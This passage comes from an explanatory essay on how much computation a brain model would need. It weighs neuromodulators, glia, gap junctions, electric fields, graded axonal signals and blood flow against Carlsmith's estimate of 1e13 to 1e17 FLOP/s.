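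If neuromodulators often act this precisely, a model can't always use one value for a whole group of cells. It might need to treat serotonin release more like transmission at another set of synapses. But Zheng and colleagues found only about 6 to 12 release sites per neuron for serotonin or oxytocin, compared with thousands of ordinary synapses. If each neuron had ten sites and each site released once a second, each neuromodulator would add 1e12 events a second across the brain, a hundredth of the 1e14 spikes that arrive at synapses. The true number could be higher, because Zheng and colleagues looked mainly at cell bodies and most synapses are on dendrites.

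Their results also complicate the claim that peptide release is rare. When electrical pulses were ten seconds apart, nearly every pulse released at least one vesicle at the oxytocin sites they imaged. Under sustained stimulation at 16 pulses a second, the supply ran down, and the neurons replaced only about one vesicle for every 50 pulses in one brain region and one for every 900 in another. In the long run, then, release may be about as rare as Leng and Ludwig thought.

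Neurons can control the release of neuromodulators in complicated ways. *Navigating Central Oxytocin Transport*, a review, describes how oxytocin neurons respond to their own oxytocin, for instance during lactation. The oxytocin frees calcium stored inside the cell and moves more vesicles into position, which prompts further release. A model would have to track this buildup, but a few slow variables per neuron might be enough.

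### How astrocytes communicate with neurons

There is evidence that glia process information, although biologists long thought that they mostly support neurons by supplying them or insulating their axons. The evidence is strongest for astrocytes, which extend thin arms around blood vessels and synapses. An astrocyte has receptors for many of the chemicals that neurons release. When these receptors detect a signal, the calcium concentration rises in one small part of the astrocyte or throughout it. The astrocyte can then release chemicals of its own or change the concentrations of ions and neurotransmitters around nearby neurons. This can make the neurons more or less likely to fire and strengthen or weaken their synapses.

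Some of these responses are much faster than others. In 2018, Stobart and colleagues found calcium responses in astrocytes about 120 milliseconds after activity in neurons. Earlier work by Panatier and colleagues had shown that a single stimulus to a synapse can set off a local response. Calcium responses throughout an astrocyte can last tens of seconds. Calcium can also spread from one glial cell to the next in a wave. *Glial Signaling*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, cites an experiment on rat retinas in which these waves travelled at about 14 micrometres a second, roughly a million times slower than a spike.

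Carlsmith's main example of glia affecting behaviour is a 2019 experiment by Mu and colleagues on larval zebrafish. These fish hold their position in a current by swimming in the direction the scenery appears to move. When Mu and colleagues arranged the surroundings so that the fish made no progress by swimming, neurons that release noradrenaline became active and calcium rose in the radial astroglia, which resemble the astrocytes of mammals. The astroglia accumulated evidence that swimming was futile, and the fish then gave up. Blocking the calcium rise made the fish less likely to give up, and triggering it artificially made them stop swimming.

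Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the astroglia make the fish stop swimming. They held each fish in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes below it. In some periods the stripes responded to the tail as if the fish were swimming forward, and in others the tail had no effect on them. When the tail no longer affected the stripes, the fish first swam harder and then stopped for tens of seconds.

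Noradrenaline caused both reactions. It quickly stimulated the circuits for swimming. It also raised calcium in the astroglia, which released ATP. Enzymes outside the cells turned the ATP into adenosine, which activated neurons that suppress swimming. A drug that blocked the astroglia's response to noradrenaline left the initial burst of effort intact but made the fish less likely to stop. Fish stopped for less time if their astroglia had an added pump to remove calcium, or if they were given caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors.

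This makes it harder to dismiss glia as only support cells, but it adds little to the computing power a model would likely need. Calcium and ATP rose throughout the hindbrain and took tens of seconds to return to normal. A model might capture this with a few slowly changing values for noradrenaline, calcium, ATP and adenosine, shared across the region. Smaller, local calcium events would be harder to model with little computing power. They continued in the fish with the added pump, and the experiment did not show what they contribute.

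### How many glia there are and how much energy they use

The best counts give about one glial cell per neuron across the whole brain, although the ratio varies by region and Carlsmith gives about three to one in the cerebral cortex. AI Impacts looked for research supporting the once-common claim of ten to one and found none. If an average glial cell took as much computation to model as an average neuron, including glia would roughly double the total at most. Counting only astrocytes, which make up 20% to 40% of glia, would add less. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Kording also expected a factor of two, but thought existing estimates were probably wrong by so many orders of magnitude that glia would not make the difference.

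The weak point is the assumption that a glial cell takes as much computation as a neuron. Carlsmith acknowledged that an astrocyte may have more connections than a neuron, and cited a 2006 estimate by Oberheim and colleagues that a single human astrocyte serves about two million synapses. That number can't be typical, because if the brain has 1e11 glia, it has 2e10 to 4e10 astrocytes, which at that rate would serve 4e16 to 8e16 synapses, at least 40 times as many as the brain has. Astrocytes occupy separate territories, so shared synapses are unlikely to explain the difference. Dividing the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses among its astrocytes gives an average of roughly 2,500 to 50,000 each.

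The more important number is therefore the number of synapses. Suppose that the part of an astrocyte next to each synapse has its own calcium level, and that a model updates it ten times a second to capture responses as fast as 120 milliseconds:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 10 updates a second = 1e15 to 1e16 updates a second

At one FLOP per update, this is 1% to 10% of the top of Carlsmith's range but at least 100 times the bottom. At 100 FLOPs per update, which might be necessary if neighbouring parts of the astrocyte influence one another, the total would be 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. So counting cells does not establish that glia add less than a factor of two. If the local calcium simply faded after each spike, a model could avoid most of this computation, as it could with the synaptic flags used in learning.

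Carlsmith also argued from energy use. Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. By their figures, neurons account for 96% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter, where most of the cell bodies and synapses are, and 68% in the white matter, which consists mainly of axons. If glia did more of the brain's information-processing than neurons, they would do it using far less energy. Carlsmith thought that evolution would then probably have favoured more glia than neurons.

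AI Impacts makes the same case but calls it only mild evidence. To match a neuron's computation on 3% of its energy, a glial cell would have to be about 33 times as efficient. That might be possible if neurons spend most of their energy sending spikes over long distances while glia process information locally. AI Impacts considered a similar division of labour and found it unlikely given what neuroscientists know. The 3% figure is also uncertain. Lennie attributed 10% of the neocortex's energy to glia's resting voltage alone, which is more than Zhu and colleagues leave for all non-neuronal cells in the grey matter.

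Energy use is better evidence that glia don't do most of the brain's computation than that they take little computation to model. Local calcium changes in glia, like the chemistry of learning, might use very little energy and still take a lot of computation to track, perhaps 1e16 FLOP/s.

The experts disagreed more about whether glia compute at all than about how much they would add to the estimate. Zador thought glia were very important for understanding disease but unlikely to matter for computation. Marblestone thought they clearly play a computational role, and mentioned the zebrafish experiment, but he saw no evidence that including them would change estimates by orders of magnitude. Neither offered a calculation, and Zador said that his views about which mechanisms matter came mainly from gut feeling and scientific taste, and that results would show whether he was right.

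One way to get that proof would be to build a detailed model of an animal's brain, leave out the glia or the neuropeptides, and see whether it still behaves like the animal. Few people could try this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on reproducing brains in software, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping fields.

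## Gap junctions, electric fields and lesser signals

Gap junctions are channels that let current flow directly between two cells. They are faster and more specific than most neuromodulators. According to the full report on Coefficient Giving's website, they pass signals between neurons in a fraction of a millisecond. Current can often flow both ways, and it can flow even when neither cell is close to firing.

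Carlsmith's tests of speed and spatial precision therefore give no reason to expect gap junctions to take little computation. He guessed that they add little mainly because of his sense that experts treat their role as relatively minor. He also noted that they seem to be much rarer than chemical synapses and more limited in what they can do, since a chemical synapse can, for example, amplify a signal.

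### How much computation a gap junction needs

The equation for a gap junction is simple. Jordan, Helias and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Communication in Distributed Simulations of Spiking Neuronal Networks With Gap Junctions*, give it as:

Current from cell A to cell B = strength of the junction × (voltage of A − voltage of B)

The two voltages change all the time, so the current does too. Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that a gap junction can be modeled as a connection that updates every timestep rather than every time a spike occurs. With one-millisecond timesteps, that means 1,000 updates a second, compared with about one spike a second at a chemical synapse. Carlsmith saw that gap junctions would then have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses for their updates not to dominate:

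1e11 gap junctions × 1,000 updates a second = 1e14 updates a second = 1e14 synapses × 1 spike a second

If the brain had 1e12 gap junctions, they would produce 1e15 updates a second. That is ten times the number of spikes through synapses, but still well within Carlsmith's overall range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Eliasmith thought gap junctions probably would not add much because they are not very common. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Pearlmutter called their small number the "bottom line". Neither they nor Carlsmith gave a count.

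### How many gap junctions there are

Researchers have counted gap junctions only in small pieces of tissue. Jordan and colleagues cite about 60 coupled neighbours per cell in the cortex, compared with several thousand chemical synapses. But they add that gap junctions mainly connect inhibitory neurons of the same type, which are a minority of the cortex's cells. *The Anterolateral Barrel Subfield Differs from the Posteromedial Barrel Subfield*, a 2024 study of the part of the mouse cortex that processes whisker touch, looked at one such type, the parvalbumin neurons, which made up about 3% to 8% of all neurons there. The researchers found an average of 5 to 10 gap junctions per neuron, though they traced only part of each one.

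The human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The table's rough estimate uses these figures and counts each junction once, although two cells share it.

| Assumption | Gap junctions | Updates a second |
|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin neurons in the cortex, 5 junctions each | 1e9 | 1e12 |
| Parvalbumin neurons in the cortex, 60 partners each | 4e10 | 4e13 |
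| Every neuron in the cortex, 60 partners each | 5e11 | 5e14 |
| Every neuron in the brain, 60 partners each | 3e12 | 3e15 |
| 1% to 10% of all connections | 1e12 to 1e14 | 1e15 to 1e17 |

The last row comes from *Alternative neural systems*, a review of nervous systems in simple animals, which mentions in passing that about 1% to 10% of connections in human brains are electrical. That range is hard to reconcile with the cortical counts, because even 60 partners for every neuron in the brain would only just reach the bottom of it.

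*Alternative neural systems* also puts the share of synapses that are electrical at about 10% in the worm *C. elegans*. Other brain regions could still differ from the cortex, which holds only 15% to 25% of the brain's neurons. *Feed-forward recruitment of electrical synapses enhances synchronous spiking* reported in 2020 that in the mouse cerebellum, electrical synapses between basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, are more common than chemical ones.

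In *Photomapping electrically coupled networks of the mature thalamus and cortex* (2026), Vaughn, Uygun and colleagues developed a faster way to find these connections. They recorded from one neuron in a slice of mouse brain and used light to activate its neighbours one at a time. If a gap junction joined the two cells, the neighbour's activity made the recorded neuron fire earlier. In the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons that may help direct attention, they tested 501 pairs and found 83 electrical synapses. Neurons with any electrical synapses had one to four coupled neighbours, which is a minimum because only about six neighbours were tested per neuron. A computer model of the same region, in *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* (2023), predicts 2 to 20 coupled neighbours.

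Although gap junctions between neurons are rare, astrocytes have many. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) measured 0.054 gap-junction sites per cubic micrometre on astrocytes in samples of hippocampus and cortex, compared with 0.039 inhibitory synapses. At that density, a human brain of about 1.2 litres would have roughly 6e13 of these sites. Updating each one every millisecond would take at least 6e16 FLOP/s. But calcium signals travel slowly between astrocytes, and at ten updates a second the figure would fall to 6e14 FLOP/s.

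### Whether gap junctions are easy to model

Pearlmutter expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they are roughly linear and involve no time delays, and the arithmetic supports this. Each update takes about four operations: finding the voltage difference, multiplying it by the junction's strength, adding the result to one cell and subtracting it from the other. Because two neurons share each junction, a neuron with 60 partners accounts for 30 junctions, or 120 FLOPs per timestep, the same number the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron model needs. Even if every neuron had 60 partners, gap junctions would only double the high estimate for firing decisions. Alongside Izhikevich's simpler model, they would increase the total about tenfold, to 1.3e16 FLOP/s.

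Gap junctions' lack of delay helps less than Pearlmutter suggested when many computers share a simulation. A spike takes time to reach its target, so computers can update their neurons every 0.1 milliseconds and exchange spikes only once a millisecond. To simulate a gap junction, a computer needs the other cell's voltage immediately. Jordan and colleagues had each computer estimate how the voltages would change over the next millisecond and repeat the calculation until the estimates settled. They also stopped sending each computer data it did not need. This second change made a simulation of about 600,000 neurons with 60 partners each more than 20 times faster. The difficulty was moving data, and Carlsmith's budget assumes that a computer can do this well enough.

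Stephen Larson was less confident that gap junctions are simple. He co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he said that gap junctions can contribute to non-linear and nearly chaotic activity in a network, and that more non-linear systems generally take more computation to simulate. Small errors grow quickly in a nearly chaotic system, so reproducing its exact course may require very short timesteps. Carlsmith estimates only the computing power needed to perform the same tasks as the brain, which may not require following that exact course.

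Marblestone thought it was an interesting open question whether gap junctions could create computationally demanding interactions between different parts of neurons. But he told Open Philanthropy that some gap junctions link neurons so quickly that modellers treat the cells as a single neuron, which would reduce the computation needed. Neuroscientists often think of gap junctions as supporting oscillations or other coordinated activity, which might not need much computation either.

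Gap junctions do more than synchronize neurons. Carlsmith cites a 2013 study of the mouse retina in which a network of electrically coupled neurons registered the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed. *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* (Vaughn and Haas, 2022) describes how gap junctions can also inhibit neurons. The membranes of coupled cells filter out fast voltage changes, so a brief spike may hardly get through, while the longer dip in voltage that follows it does. A model with the simple equation above and ordinary membranes would produce this effect without further operations. Some gap junctions also change in strength with activity or carry current better in one direction, and modeling this would require a few extra operations.

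*The Anterolateral Barrel Subfield Differs from the Posteromedial Barrel Subfield* describes the influence of gap junctions on the activity of the living cortex, and on behaviour, as almost unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues also list them among the details whose importance for brain emulation is poorly understood. Vaughn and colleagues blame the lack of tools, since the standard method requires electrodes in two cells at once and most maps of the brain's wiring leave out electrical synapses.

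Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford University, thought that when a level of detail is very hard to understand, neuroscientists often move on to another, even if the first is important (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019*). This weakens the argument that gap junctions add little because experts rarely emphasize them. The counts and the arithmetic are better reasons to think so. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, has described a technique called LinCx that adds engineered electrical synapses to living animals and may help to test what gap junctions do.

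### Electric fields

Active neurons also create electric fields that can change the voltage of nearby neurons. These ephaptic effects need no synapse or channel between the cells. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues showed that a slow wave of activity could pass between two physically separated pieces of hippocampus, and that it stopped when they cancelled the electric field. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) reports that the largest gap it crossed was 400 micrometres. In *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* (2022), higher-frequency waves of up to 50 cycles a second also crossed a complete cut, travelling at about 0.1 metres a second.

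Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) found that electric fields changed the voltage of rat neurons by less than 0.5 millivolts, which is less than a thirtieth of the 15 millivolts between resting voltage and the threshold for firing. Yet the fields could strongly affect when the neurons fired, particularly if the fields fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. A small change in voltage can make a neuron fire slightly sooner if it is already close to its threshold.

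Neurons in a living brain constantly receive synaptic currents that are mostly missing in a slice, and this noise might drown out such small effects. Carlsmith cites a 2015 review by Anastassiou and Koch that said the biggest open question about ephaptic coupling was its functional role. Zador told Open Philanthropy that ephaptic communication was unlikely to be important to the brain's information processing.

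Better evidence now comes from living animals. *Fields or firings?*, a 2023 review, describes experiments, from the laboratory that ran the 2019 study, that found ephaptic effects in anaesthetised rats. Other researchers, recording both inside and outside living mice, found ephaptic coupling in the cerebellum between Purkinje cells, which have very large dendrites, and the climbing fibres that wrap around them. These results make it harder to dismiss ephaptic effects as a product of laboratory slices. But the rats were anaesthetised and so performed no tasks, and the cerebellum's tightly packed, parallel dendrites suit it unusually well to such effects.

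If electric fields do matter, the computation required depends on whether a model simulates the field or only summarises its influence. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an emulation might have to divide the space between cells into small elements and calculate the field in each. If each element took ten FLOPs per millisecond, calculating the field across the brain's 1.2 litres would require about 1e16 FLOP/s with cubes 10 micrometres wide. Cubes one micrometre wide would require about 1e19 FLOP/s, a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range.

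Pearlmutter had a summary in mind when he called ephaptic effects "in the noise". He thought one number could cover thousands of synapses. A model could add each neuron's activity to a local total and then use that total to adjust the neuron's voltage:

1e11 neurons × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 timesteps a second = 2e14 FLOP/s

That would increase the computation for Izhikevich's neuron model by about 15%. Fields that fluctuate fewer than eight times a second would need perhaps a tenth as many updates. Zador also expected ephaptic communication to add little computation, because he regarded it as a form of global signaling.

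Marblestone wanted to know whether electric fields could support the same combinations of inputs as synapses. A neuron with thousands of synapses can respond differently depending on which are active. If a field only adds up the activity around it, many different patterns produce the same total, so even a very fast field would carry little information.

Some ephaptic signals are more specific than this. Basket cells in the cerebellum form a cap around the place where a Purkinje cell's spikes begin. According to *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025), the cap confines the current from the basket cell's spike, and this current inhibits the Purkinje cell very quickly. One shared number for the region would miss this effect, but a modeller could treat the connection as another kind of synapse that acts when a spike arrives. Such connections would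 then add much computation only if they were about as common as ordinary synapses.

*Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* (2020) proposes, based on modeling, that electric fields might quickly combine information from different areas of the cortex. This would give fields a larger role than the experts in Carlsmith's report expected.

### Signals along axons that are not ordinary spikes

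The base count treats a spike as all or nothing. In some neurons, the amount of neurotransmitter a spike releases depends on its height and duration, and can also depend on voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Other neurons release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Carlsmith found examples in early sensory systems and in invertebrates. Larson pointed out that neurons in *C. elegans* signal through chemical synapses, although almost none of them spike.

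Carlsmith wrote that he did not feel "very informed or clear" about these signals, which he had looked into only briefly. Most of the studies he saw showed that an effect could occur in a dish, not that it was widespread in living animals. Many of the effects required a neuron's voltage to stay raised for 100 milliseconds to several seconds, though lowering the voltage could work within 15 to 50 milliseconds. Small voltage changes fade as they travel down the axon, so they may not reach distant synapses. As with gap junctions, he relied mainly on the fact that neuroscientists do not seem to treat these signals as central.

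Signals that only alter the effect of a spike would probably take little computation to model. When a spike arrives, the model could look up the sending neuron's recent voltage and adjust the synapse's response, which might take a few extra FLOPs per spike. Continuous release could take more because the synapse transmits at every timestep. If 1% of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses worked this way, they would need 1e15 to 1e16 updates a second. If all of them did, they would need 1e17 to 1e18. Nothing in Carlsmith's report suggests that continuous release is anywhere near that common in the human brain.

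Pearlmutter also mentioned that axons have different lengths, so spikes take different amounts of time to arrive. He thought this might require more storage and communication, neither of which counts towards the FLOP/s estimate.

### Blood flow

Blood flow increases in active parts of the brain, which is how fMRI scanners detect activity. Most researchers explain the increase as a way to supply energy, remove waste and regulate temperature. In 2008, Moore and Cao proposed that blood flow also helps process information. It could deliver nitric oxide to neurons, change the shape of their membranes, warm or cool their synapses, or act on them through astrocytes.

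Blood flow can respond within 200 milliseconds of neural activity, but Moore and Cao thought its effects were only as precise as a cortical column, a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 cells. Dividing all 1e11 neurons into groups of that size gives 1e7 to 1e8 groups. Updating every group ten times a second, at 10,000 FLOPs per update, would take only 1e12 to 1e13 FLOP/s.

Larson said that researchers generally regard blood flow as a sign of information processing rather than part of it, like the heat from a computer chip. But he had tried and failed to show that functional models can ignore the brain's temperature. A model that included temperature could still use one value for a whole group of neurons.
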